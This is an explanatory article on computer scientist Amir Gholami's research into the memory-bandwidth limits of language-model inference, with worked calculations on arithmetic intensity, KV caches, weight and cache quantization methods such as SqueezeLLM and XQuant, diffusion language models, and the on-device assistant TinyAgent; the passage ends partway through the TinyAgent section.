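# Amir Gholami on memory limits, efficient inference and the scaling of AI models

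## Why moving data limits language models

Amir Gholami is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). He studies how to train and run neural networks efficiently, and is best known for arguing that large AI models are expensive to run because chips can now do arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the numbers. When a language model answers a single user, most of the time therefore goes into moving data, and faster arithmetic alone would save very little time.

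Gholami came to AI from large-scale scientific computing. According to a conference biography, SC17's *Amir Gholami*, he did his doctorate with George Biros at the University of Texas at Austin, on the automatic analysis of medical images of tumours, and then joined Kurt Keutzer's group at Berkeley. He was also on the NVIDIA team that first made it possible to train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, according to UXL Foundation's *Amir Gholami AI HPC 2022* (2022). Patent Leaderboard's page on a co-inventor, *Alex Fit-Florea*, lists him under the surname Gholaminejad as an inventor on a 2025 NVIDIA patent on low-precision processing. He and four colleagues published the memory argument as a blog post on 29 March 2021, and *IEEE Micro* published a later version in 2024, according to the paper's data repository on GitHub.

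### The memory wall

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace the idea that moving data limits computing to 1990, when John Ousterhout warned that memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units) was falling behind processor speed. They credit William Wulf and Sally McKee with coining the name "memory wall" in 1995.

Wulf and McKee considered a processor that finds 80 percent of its data in its cache, a small and fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20 percent from DRAM, the larger and slower memory outside it. One item in five comes from DRAM, so if each such fetch takes more than five ticks of the processor's clock, the processor waits for memory, and speeding up its arithmetic doesn't shorten the job. Processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster, and Wulf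 and McKee noted that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially."

Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against about two decades of server hardware. A chip's peak FLOP/s is the maximum number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplications or additions, it can do per second. By their trend lines, peak FLOP/s grew 3.0 times every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6 times, and the bandwidth of interconnects, the links between chips, 1.4 times. Over 20 years that compounds to about 60,000 times for arithmetic, 100 times for DRAM and 30 times for interconnects. To keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, a program must therefore do about 600 times as much work on each byte it fetches from DRAM as it did at the start.

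Peak FLOP/s probably grew partly because of narrower number formats, as well as better circuits. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which Gholami worked on at NVIDIA, with increasing hardware computing power more than tenfold. A fair comparison of chips over time therefore has to use the same number format.

Besides bandwidth, Gholami and colleagues include memory capacity (how many bytes a device can hold) and latency (the delay before the first byte arrives) in the problem. Latency has been harder to improve than bandwidth. A model too large for one chip can be split across several, but the chips then have to exchange data over links that are slower than their own memory.

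### How a language model produces text

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in large matrices. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and for a chatbot it has two stages.

In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. It loads a weight matrix once and multiplies it by the vectors for all the prompt's tokens, so it uses each weight in hundreds or thousands of calculations. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because every token depends on those before it. For each token, the chip has to load all of the weights again, but it has only a single vector to multiply them by.

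Decode also requires reading data about earlier tokens. The model's attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one, using two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. Recalculating these vectors at every step would waste a lot of arithmetic, so the software keeps them in memory as the KV cache and rereads them for each new token. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), on which Gholami is the last author, says that the cache avoids most of the repeated calculation but requires more memory and bandwidth.

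### Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point

How much a chip gets out of each byte it fetches has a standard measure:

arithmetic intensity = FLOPs performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory

Every chip has a corresponding threshold, its ridge point:

ridge point = peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth

Work with an arithmetic intensity below the ridge point is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units finish early and sit idle until more data arrives. A faster arithmetic unit helps only with work above the ridge point, which is compute-bound.

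Decode can fall far below the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 16 GB. For the PCIe version of its H100 data-center chip, NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 2 TB/s (trillion bytes per second), so reading the weights once takes 8 milliseconds. The chip's advertised 16-bit speed of 1,513 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zero, and its speed on ordinary matrices is about 756 TFLOP/s. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires 16 billion FLOPs, which take the chip 0.02 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle over 99 percent of the time. The arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte, while the ridge point is 378.

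On the same chip, prefill for a 1,000-token prompt is compute-bound. The arithmetic is 1,000 times that for one token and takes about 21 milliseconds, while the chip still reads the weights only once, which takes 8 milliseconds. Writing a 1,000-token answer requires roughly the same number of FLOPs but takes at least 8 seconds.

Moving data also uses energy. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023), a survey by Sehoon Kim, Coleman Hooper, Gholami and others, cites figures for one chip technology in which reading from a small on-chip buffer uses about 6 times as much energy as a multiply-and-add, and reading from external DRAM uses about 200 times as much.

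### Counting the bytes in BERT and GPT-2

The survey and the memory wall paper both base their argument on a comparison of three older language models. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are encoders, which take in a whole text at once, much as in prefill. GPT-2 is a decoder, which writes one token at a time. The GPT-2 version compared has 12 layers and the same dimensions as BERT-Base, so the two do similar calculations and differ mainly in the order they do them. The researchers calculated the FLOPs and the bytes moved, assuming 8-bit values and a batch size of 1 (one request at a time), then timed the models on an Intel Gold 6242 processor.

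| Tokens | BERT-Base, billion FLOPs | GPT-2, billion FLOPs | BERT-Base, GB moved | GPT-2, GB moved | BERT-Base, FLOPs per byte | GPT-2, FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 0.14 | 11.1 | 160 | 2 |
| 512 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 0.42 | 46.2 | 231 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 1,324 | 1,012 | 11.2 | 508 | 118 | 2 |

At 128 tokens the FLOPs are almost equal, but GPT-2 moves about 80 times as many bytes. Nearly all of that traffic comes from rereading the same weights for each token. The model's layers hold about 85 million weights at one byte each, so reading them 128 times moves almost 11 GB.

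GPT-2 was the slowest of the three models at every sequence length, even though BERT-Large has twice as many layers and does more arithmetic. The number of bytes moved would easily explain this result, which is hard to account for if runtime depended mainly on FLOPs.

Encoders have this problem too. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* attributes about half of the bytes BERT-Base moves at 4,096 tokens to minor steps, such as normalizing the numbers between layers, that account for 1 percent of the FLOPs. The intensities in the table are upper limits because they assume a chip's local memory can hold both matrices in each multiplication. When the researchers modelled an accelerator with realistic memory sizes and wider intermediate values, BERT-Base's intensity at 4,096 tokens fell from 118 to 47.

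The experiment is limited because it used one general-purpose processor and small models that are now many years old. Running 128 short steps instead of one long one probably also adds some software overhead, which the timings do not separate from the time spent on memory traffic. But the byte count depends on how decoding works and hardly at all on the processor, and it carries over to newer models. Kim and colleagues modelled Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card with a ridge point of about 202 FLOPs per byte. They found that prefill was compute-bound and decode was memory-bound.

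### Serving many users at once

Large services reduce the data moved per request by grouping requests into batches. The chip then reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. With 16-bit weights and short texts, a batch of B requests has an arithmetic intensity of about B, so 378 simultaneous requests would be enough to reach the ridge point on the H100 in the worked example. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their conclusion may not hold for large batches, or for tasks like summarizing long documents, where most of the work is reading the prompt.

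What batching cannot share is the KV cache, since each user has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues set out the consequence in general form. Let d be the model's width (the length of the vector that represents a token), L the number of tokens in each user's prompt, and B the batch size. Leaving out constant factors, one decode step needs

FLOPs ∝ B·d² + B·L·d

bytes ∝ d² + B·L·d

The d² terms come from the weights and the L·d terms from attention. Of the four terms, only the one for reading the weights lacks a B, because the whole batch shares that read. When the prompts are very short compared with d, the weight terms dominate and the intensity grows in proportion to B. When L is much larger than d, the attention terms dominate, B cancels out, and the intensity approaches a constant, however many users join the batch.

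In Llama 3 8B, the keys and values for one token take up about 0.13 MB in 16 bits, so a user with 2,000 tokens of context adds 0.26 GB to what the chip must read at each step. On the H100 above, reading that data takes 0.13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that user takes about 0.02 milliseconds. Each additional user with this much context adds about six times as much reading time as arithmetic time, so no batch size can make this decode compute-bound. Reading and arithmetic add equal time when the context is a little over 300 tokens, which is shorter than most documents and many chatbot conversations.

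Batching still greatly increases throughput. With 60 such users, the caches hold about as much data as the weights, so each step takes twice as long as for one user, but the chip produces around 30 times as many tokens per second. A provider could keep adding users until the chip's 80 GB were full, at about 240 users. Reading the entire memory at each step would then take 40 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take only 5 or 6. These ideal figures ignore all other overhead.

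Kim and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate 128-token answers on an 80 GB A100, an earlier NVIDIA data-center chip. With 128-token prompts, larger batches produced substantially more tokens per second, up to a batch size of 16. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, batching helped less, which the researchers attributed to reading large KV caches.

The objection is partly right, because the figure of 1 FLOP per byte is accurate for a single user but much too low for a busy service. For long contexts, though, decode stays memory-bound at any batch size unless the model or the software makes the cache smaller.

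### Has the gap kept widening?

The trend lines in *AI and Memory Wall* end before the current generation of chips, but manufacturers' specifications allow a rough update. The table covers NVIDIA's data-center chips from the A100 to Rubin, the newest, which is now in full production. The second column gives each chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic on ordinary matrices, and the ridge point is that speed divided by the chip's memory bandwidth.

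| Chip | Peak, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit | Ridge point, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB) | 312 | 1.6 | 195 | 390 |
| H100 SXM | 990 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| H200 SXM | 990 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the ridge point has risen only slightly from the A100 to Rubin, from 195 on the A100's data sheet (NVIDIA, 2020) to 208 by NVIDIA's current figures. The H100 raised it because, according to NVIDIA's specifications, it had about three times the A100's arithmetic speed but only twice its bandwidth. The H200 lowered it again, since NVIDIA lists the same arithmetic speed with faster memory. The B300 then raised it, based on the arithmetic speed in Glenn Lockwood's reference notes and the bandwidth in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

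If the whole period is counted as six years, 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth each grew by a factor of about 2.3 every two years. That is slower than the older trend of 3.0 for arithmetic speed and much faster than the older trend of 1.6 for memory bandwidth.

According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, NVIDIA first advertised Rubin with 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth, then asked its suppliers for memory that ran well above industry-standard speeds to catch up with a competing chip from AMD. The suppliers had trouble meeting its target of 22 TB/s, which also appears in NVIDIA's preliminary specifications. At 13 TB/s, Rubin's ridge point would have been 308, the highest in the table.

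The memory wall is still getting higher for providers that run their models in 8 bits, as many now have reason to. NVIDIA has put much of its recent effort into narrow number formats, and Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8 bits as in 16. Its 8-bit ridge point is 911, up from 591 for the H100. (The A100's 390 is for integers, because that chip has no 8-bit floating-point mode.) Using 8 bits instead of 16 also halves the bytes per parameter, so decode for one user starts from an intensity of 2 instead of 1. Even after allowing for that, a batch that shares only its weights needs about 456 requests to reach Rubin's ridge point, compared with 295 on the H100.

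The links between chips have also fallen further behind the chips' computing speed. The bandwidth of NVIDIA's NVLink rose fivefold, from 600 GB/s on the A100 to 3 TB/s on Rubin, while 16-bit arithmetic sped up almost 13 times. NVLink's bandwidth grew about 1.7 times every two years, faster than the 1.4 times that Gholami and colleagues found for interconnects. The widening gap directly affects models too large for one chip, which must send data over these links.

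None of this brings decode for a single user close to the ridge point. On Rubin, the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need about 0.8 milliseconds per token to read its weights and 0.004 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Both times have fallen a lot, but the chip's arithmetic units would still be idle for more than 99 percent of each step. Researchers outside Gholami's group describe the problem similarly. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, Mohamed Abdelfattah of Cornell University calls inference "increasingly dominated by memory bandwidth" (Abdelfattah (2026), in *Extreme Codesign for Efficient AI*). NVIDIA now offers a separate accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, designed to work alongside Rubin and generate tokens quickly.

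## Three ways to move less data

Software can reduce the data a chip reads for each token by storing each number in fewer bits, by recalculating some numbers instead of reading them, or by producing several tokens each time the chip reads the weights. Gholami and his co-authors have worked on all three. Storing numbers in fewer bits has the best evidence so far.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

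Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits is called quantization. A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so the software has to round every weight to one of 16 levels. In the simplest scheme the levels are evenly spaced, and the distance between them is the scale factor, S. Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*, define it as

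S = (β − α) ÷ (2^b − 1)

where α and β are the lowest and highest values in the range, and b is the number of bits. If the range is centred on zero, the software divides each weight by S, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that. Multiplying the stored number by S gives back an approximation of the weight.

*Quantization Methods for Efficient ML Inference* (Gholami, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses weights between −5.64 and 5.64 as an example. With 8 bits, S is about 0.044, so a weight of 2.70 becomes 61, which converts back to almost exactly 2.70. With 4 bits, S is about 0.75, so the same weight becomes 4, which converts back to 3.01, and a weight of 0.34 becomes zero.

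Outliers make this much worse. Suppose one weight in the matrix is 56.4. The range must stretch tenfold to include it, S rises to 7.5, and every weight smaller than about 3.8 becomes zero. Real models have such outliers. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) report in *SqueezeLLM* that about 99.9 percent of the weights in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, lie within roughly a tenth of the full range. Evenly spaced levels therefore mostly cover values that almost no weight has.

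### SqueezeLLM

SqueezeLLM, on which Gholami was one of three joint first authors, spaces the levels unevenly. Three bits allow only eight levels, and the method places them close to the weights that most affect the model's output.

To find those weights, the researchers estimated how much the model's error would grow if each weight changed slightly. In a fully trained model, small changes have almost no first-order effect on the error, so the damage depends on the second-order term, which grows with the square of the change. Calculating that term exactly is too expensive. The researchers approximated it from the gradients on 100 text samples and ignored interactions between weights. They then chose the levels that minimize

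Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²

where wᵢ is a weight, Q(wᵢ) is the level it rounds to, and Fᵢ is its estimated sensitivity.

With uneven levels, the chip can't do arithmetic directly on the 3-bit codes, so it looks up each one in a small table and multiplies in 16 bits as before. This would be a poor choice for compute-bound work, but during decoding for a single user the arithmetic units are mostly idle anyway.

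SqueezeLLM also takes 0.45 percent of the weights out of the matrix and stores them separately in 16 bits. Most of these are outliers, and the rest are the most sensitive weights. The remaining weights then span a much narrower range.

The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is based on the probability a model gives to each actual next token in a text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B on C4, a collection of web text, with speed measured for one user on an RTX A6000. GPTQ is an earlier quantization method from another group.

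| Version of LLaMA-7B | Perplexity | Speed | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.08 | 1× | 12.7 |
| 3-bit, evenly spaced levels | 28.26 | 2.3× | 2.9 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 9.55 | 2.3× | 2.9 |
| 3-bit, SqueezeLLM levels only | 7.75 | 2.1× | 2.9 |
| 3-bit, SqueezeLLM with separate outliers | 7.56 | 1.9× | 3.1 |

Placing the levels well accounts for nearly all of the improvement over simple rounding. Separating the outliers improves quality a little more but slows the model slightly. GPTQ came much closer to SqueezeLLM (7.89) when it used a separate scale for each group of 128 weights, though that version ran very slowly in these tests.

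On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best 3-bit versions of five Vicuna chat models scored 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points below the originals, so the abstract's description of 3-bit compression as "lossless" is too strong. At 4 bits there was hardly any loss.

### How much faster 4-bit weights can be

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 can make memory-bound decoding at most four times as fast. In the earlier H100 example, the time to read an 8-billion-parameter model falls from 8 milliseconds to 2.

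In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and colleagues write that 4-bit inference can reduce model size and latency by "up to 8×". They cite the 2021 survey, which measures savings from 32-bit numbers and so counts 1-bit storage as a 32-fold reduction. Going from 32 bits to 4 is an eightfold reduction, but language models usually start at 16 bits, so fourfold is the fairer figure.

Measured gains are smaller still. SqueezeLLM ran LLaMA-7B 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast at 4 bits. Its 3-bit timings suggest that the gain is limited because some of the time goes on something other than reading weights, which quantizing them does not reduce. The A6000 can read 768 GB per second, so reading the weights should take about 17 milliseconds per token for the 16-bit model and about 4 for the 3-bit model. The measured times were 25 and 12 milliseconds, about 8 milliseconds longer in both cases.

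Fitting a model into memory can matter more than speed. LLaMA-65B needs at least 130 GB with 16-bit weights. With 3-bit weights, it took up about 25 GB and ran on a single 48 GB card.

### Fewer bits for the KV cache

For long contexts, the KV cache becomes the larger problem. In an example from *VeriCache* (2026), a context of 2,000 tokens needs about 0.3 GB of cache per request, so an 80 GB chip has room for about 50 requests at once. At 100,000 tokens, the cache grows to 15 GB per request, and only one request fits.

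*KVQuant* (2024), whose last author is Gholami, applies SqueezeLLM's ideas to the cache. It places the levels unevenly, based on a small sample of text, and stores about 1 percent of the values separately as outliers. In tests reported in *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2026), 4-bit KVQuant shrank the cache of Llama-2-7B to 27 percent of its 16-bit size. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose only from 5.47 to 5.49. At 2 bits, perplexity rose to 5.99.

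In practice, people have also settled on about four bits. AMD recommends 4-bit keys and values as the production default for TurboQuant, a newer cache compression method. Its engineers had to write their own low-level code to get good speed, and their version ran up to 3.6 times as fast as the open-source implementation. That shows how much the software matters, but it doesn't measure TurboQuant's speed against an uncompressed cache. According to a June 2026 post by Wei Huang and colleagues on NVIDIA's *Efficient AI* site, 4-bit floating-point numbers are also starting to be used for arithmetic in training and inference, as well as for storage. Doing the arithmetic in four bits would also help compute-bound work, which SqueezeLLM's approach doesn't.

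Progress continues below 4 bits. After quantization, some weight values are still much more common than others, so software can give the common ones shorter codes, much as a zip file does, without losing any more information. *MINE* (Schätzle and Püschel, 2026) applies this method to a version of Llama 3.1 8B already quantized to about 2.1 bits per weight. For a single user, the compressed model ran 2.52 times as fast as the best alternative on an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and 1.48 times as fast on the more powerful RTX 5090.

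The fastest setting used 2.24 bits per weight on the first card but 3.43 on the second. Unpacking tightly coded weights takes arithmetic, and the RTX 5090 probably has less computing power to spare for each byte it reads. On such hardware, the smallest version of a model is not the fastest.

### Recomputing instead of storing

Since chips have spare computing capacity, they can also recalculate some numbers instead of keeping them in memory, a technique called rematerialization. Gholami worked on it first for training, in *Checkmate* (2019), written with Paras Jain and others.

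Training a network involves a forward pass through its layers and then a backward pass that calculates how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Checkmate keeps only some and recalculates the others when needed. It chooses which to keep by solving an optimization problem that accounts for how long each result takes to calculate and how much memory it occupies. Gholami and colleagues report that this uses up to five times less memory for 20 percent more computation.

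XQuant, which Gholami's group first posted in August 2025, uses the same trade for the KV cache. Each layer of a language model receives a vector X for every token and multiplies it by two weight matrices, one to get the token's key and the other to get its value. Normally the software stores both results. XQuant works as follows:

1. When the model processes a token, the software rounds X to a few bits and stores it in place of the key and value.
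2. For each new token, the chip reads the stored X vectors of all the earlier tokens.
3. It multiplies them by the two weight matrices to rebuild the keys and values.
4. The attention layer uses these, and the software then discards them.

In Llama-2-7B, X is the same length as a key or a value, so storing one vector instead of two halves the memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 cuts it by another factor of four. Scale factors add a little, which brings the cache to 0.13 times its original size. Tomar and colleagues measured a WikiText-2 perplexity of 5.54 with this setting, compared with 5.47 for the uncompressed cache. KIVI, another group's method, needs 2-bit keys and values to reach a similar size (0.14), and its perplexity was 6.42.

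A variant called XQuant-CL compresses further by storing how X changes from one layer to the next. Each layer adds only a fairly small correction to its input, so these changes can be rounded to 2 or 3 bits with much less loss than X itself. To rebuild X, though, the chip has to keep loading and updating a running total, which adds memory traffic. XQuant-CL is therefore better at saving memory capacity than bandwidth.

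### Where XQuant stops helping

The twofold saving disappears in many newer models because their KV caches are already smaller. An attention layer has many "heads", each of which compares tokens in its own way. In Llama-2-7B, every head has its own keys and values. In models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama-3.1-8B, several heads share one set. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a token's key and value have 1,024 numbers each, while X has 4,096, so storing X would take twice as much memory as the ordinary cache.

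Tomar and colleagues got around this by factoring the weight matrices and storing two shortened versions of X, with 1,024 numbers each. That takes exactly as much memory as storing the keys and values at the same number of bits. The remaining advantage is that rounding the shortened vectors loses less information. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and cache size as a fraction of the 16-bit cache. The 2-bit XQuant versions keep the first three layers in 4 bits.

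| Cache | Llama-2-7B, size | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, size | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1.00 | 5.47 | 1.00 | 6.24 |
| KVQuant, 4-bit | 0.27 | 5.49 | 0.27 | 6.30 |
| KVQuant, 2-bit | 0.15 | 5.99 | 0.15 | 7.45 |
| XQuant, 4-bit | 0.13 | 5.54 | 0.27 | 6.31 |
| XQuant, 2-bit | 0.08 | 11.21 | 0.15 | 7.38 |
| XQuant-CL, 2-bit | 0.08 | 5.57 | 0.15 | 6.60 |

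On Llama-3.1-8B, plain XQuant does no better than KVQuant at 4 bits and barely better at 2, but it is simpler because it needs no sample text or special handling of outliers. XQuant-CL is clearly better at 2 bits.

There is also a limit to how much a chip can recompute without slowing down. While it reads the weights, its arithmetic units can rebuild keys and values. Tomar and colleagues calculated that an H100 serving one user could rebuild about 2,300 tokens in this way for Llama-2-7B, and 40,600 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors are shorter. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In a batch, the chip reads the weights once for all users but has to rebuild each user's keys and values separately. Twenty users of Llama-3.1-8B would therefore have only about 2,000 tokens each.

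Within these limits, Llama-2-7B can't get much faster. On the same H100 figures, reading an uncompressed cache of 2,300 tokens takes only 9 percent as long as reading the weights, so removing all of that traffic would make decode at most 9 percent faster. For Llama-3.1-8B at 40,600 tokens the figure is 38 percent, but ordinary 2-bit keys and values would remove as much traffic with no recomputation.

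XQuant's memory savings are well supported, but its speed benefit has only been calculated. Tomar and colleagues report perplexity, test scores and memory use but no measured speeds, and they acknowledge that recomputation may slow decoding on some hardware. The chip company FuriosaAI lists the paper among its 2026 publications, still as a preprint, and the abstract there gives only memory savings.

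*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) includes timings for a similar idea. On five small models, rebuilding keys and values was slightly slower than copying stored ones for a single token, but faster from about 50 tokens. At 500 tokens, it took about a fifth to a third as long as copying. These results are hard to reconcile with the H100's specifications, which imply that rebuilding a token's keys and values in Llama-2-7B takes about 11 times as long as reading them in 16 bits. The timings probably include copying overhead that a well-optimized system would avoid, so they may not apply to large models on data-center chips.

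*MatKV* (2025), by contrast, found that reading stored keys and values from flash drives was faster and used less power than recomputing them on a GPU. But recomputing them there meant running the whole model over a document again, which takes far more arithmetic than XQuant's two multiplications per layer.

### Producing several tokens per pass

The remaining option is to generate more than one token each time the weights are read. In speculative decoding, an established method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The small model still drafts one token at a time, which limits the gain.

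Diffusion language models go further by starting with an answer of only blanks or random tokens and refining all of its positions in parallel over multiple steps. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Kim and colleagues compared one of them, LLaDA-8B, with Llama-3-8B, a conventional model of similar size and ability.

LLaDA had a much higher arithmetic intensity, as expected, but this didn't make it faster overall. It was quick when both the prompt and the answer were short, but its running time rose sharply as answers got longer, and with a 2,000-token prompt it was slow even for short answers. Because every position in LLaDA can depend on every other, the model can't simply reuse a KV cache and has to process the prompt and the whole answer again at each step.

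The model can divide its answer into blocks, finishing one before starting the next and keeping an approximate cache for everything outside the current block. This made LLaDA two to three times as fast, though still slower than Llama. With blocks of 32 tokens, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 63 to 74 percent.

The reason is that the researchers followed common practice and used as many refinement steps as there were tokens in the answer, so LLaDA completed only one token per step on average. It therefore read its weights as often as Llama did but did much more arithmetic each time, which is why its arithmetic intensity was higher.

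Using fewer steps would fix this, but simply cutting steps makes the answers much worse. The table shows scores for 128-token answers in blocks of 32. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs.

| Refinement steps | Tokens per step | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 73.6 | 35.4 |
| 64 | 2 | 70.6 | 32.3 |
| 32 | 4 | 61.7 | 17.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 29.7 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

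Newer methods choose more carefully which tokens to finalize at each step. *Commit Locally, Exit Globally* (2026) reports cutting the steps for a 256-token answer from 256 to about 61, with a speedup of about 4.5 times and no loss of accuracy. The test had only 100 questions, and the baseline was the same diffusion model at full length, which is slow.

Commercial models have advanced beyond the open ones compared in 2025. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), Mercury, the first commercial diffusion language model, produces more than 1,000 tokens per second per user on standard GPUs and matches the quality of leading companies' fast models. Google has released an open model, Gemma Diffusion, that refines a whole block of tokens in each pass, which moves the bottleneck from memory bandwidth to computation. NVIDIA's open Nemotron Diffusion models now have up to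 35 billion parameters. The heavy computation that refinement required was therefore a weakness of the early open models that Kim and colleagues measured, and Kim and colleagues had identified using fewer steps as the way to overcome it.

Diffusion helps much less on a busy server. Batching conventional requests already lets the chip use each weight many times, and a diffusion model uses up the spare arithmetic capacity at a smaller batch size. With blocks of 32 tokens, eight users give the chip about 256 tokens to process each time it reads the weights, enough to make an A100 compute-bound. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LLaDA's throughput stopped rising at a batch size of about 8, well below Llama's peak. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a paper on speeding up Google's model, also notes that diffusion's response-time advantage is greatest with a single user.

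## Small models, personal devices and chip design

Most of these methods are most useful when a chip serves a single user, as it usually does on a laptop or phone. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and colleagues argue that memory limits affect which models researchers outside the largest companies can train and run, and that small models could make AI much more widespread.

### Models that fit on one chip

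Training a model across many chips is hard to set up outside the big cloud companies and hard for non-experts to debug. Gholami and colleagues observe that researchers have therefore tended to design models that fit on one chip. They support this with a chart of the memory needed to train well-known networks, which shows new designs appearing each time graphics cards gained memory. They acknowledge many exceptions from companies with dedicated engineering teams, but consider them rare across the field. If they are right, recomputation methods such as Checkmate also widen the range of designs that an ordinary laboratory can try.

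The chart is fairly weak evidence, because chip memory and model size both grew for many reasons and would probably have risen together even if nobody had designed a model around a particular chip. The argument about compression is stronger, since SqueezeLLM fit LLaMA-65B onto a single card. Pruning, which removes redundant parameters, can also shrink a model. Gholami and colleagues report that existing methods could remove up to 30 percent of a network in regular blocks, or up to 80 percent as scattered individual weights, before accuracy suffered badly.

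Gholami and his co-authors expect the most from small language models, which they say "could open up completely new frontiers and enable widespread adoption of AI". A model that fit entirely in a chip's own memory, with no external DRAM, could be orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recount that Cerebras and Groq tried this by filling very large chips with SRAM, the fast memory used for caches. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM. For now, the realistic goal is a model that fits in a personal device's DRAM, so memory bandwidth still limits the speed.

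### How fast a personal device can be

For a single user, that limit is easy to calculate:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits takes up 16 GB. A device with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth can read the model about six times per second, so it can produce at most about 6 tokens per second. The table also gives limits for NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models, which has a bandwidth of 273 GB/s according to *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026).

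| Model | Size of weights (GB) | Read per token (GB) | Tokens/s at 100 GB/s | Tokens/s at 273 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16-bit | 16 | 16 | 6 | 17 |
| 8 billion, 4-bit | 4 | 4 | 25 | 68 |
| 1.1 billion, 4-bit | 0.55 | 0.55 | 180 | 500 |
| 35 billion, 3 billion active, 4-bit | 17.5 | 1.5 | 67 | 180 |

These limits ignore the KV cache and all other overhead. Six tokens per second is roughly as fast as people read, but slow for a model that writes long reasoning before its answer. Ha and colleagues use 50 tokens per second as the threshold for a smooth experience.

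The last row is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. It therefore needs the memory capacity of a large model but only the bandwidth of a small one. Ha and colleagues simulated one such model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on a DGX Spark and got over 100 tokens per second. Most leading models now use this design, so memory capacity limits personal devices more than it did when Gholami and colleagues wrote.

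### TinyAgent

The group's main demonstration of a useful small model is *TinyAgent* (2024), by Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, with Gholami as last author and Apple as a sponsor. The assistant runs entirely on a MacBook and carries out spoken or typed requests. The paper gives three reasons for running locally: people may not want to upload private data, a connection isn't always available, and sending data to a server takes time.

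TinyAgent starts from the idea that large models use many of their parameters to memorize facts, which an assistant that operates apps may not need. It has 16 functions for tasks such as sending email, looking up contacts, creating calendar events and opening files. Each function has a prewritten script, so the model only has to choose the functions, fill in their inputs and put them in order.

Suppose a user wants to invite two people to a meeting. The model writes a plan with two steps that look up the email addresses and a third that creates the event, with placeholders for the addresses. LLMCompiler, a program from the same group, runs the two lookups at the same time, inserts the results and then runs the third step.

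Small models could not do this without further training. TinyLlama-1.1B produced a correct plan 12.7 percent of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Wizard-2-7B managed 41.3 percent. They chose the wrong functions, made up function names or got the syntax wrong. Erdogan and colleagues improved them in three steps:

1. They had a large hosted model, which they describe as one "like GPT-4-Turbo", write realistic requests and matching plans for different sets of functions. After automatic checks, this gave them 80,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, for about $500. Training on these, with some irrelevant functions included in each prompt, raised success to 78.9 percent for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 83.1 percent for the larger one.
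2. They trained a separate small classifier to predict which functions a request needs, so that the prompt describes about four functions instead of 16. This halved the prompt from 2,762 tokens to 1,397 and improved success slightly. A standard search for functions with similar descriptions worked less well, because it missed supporting steps such as looking up an address.
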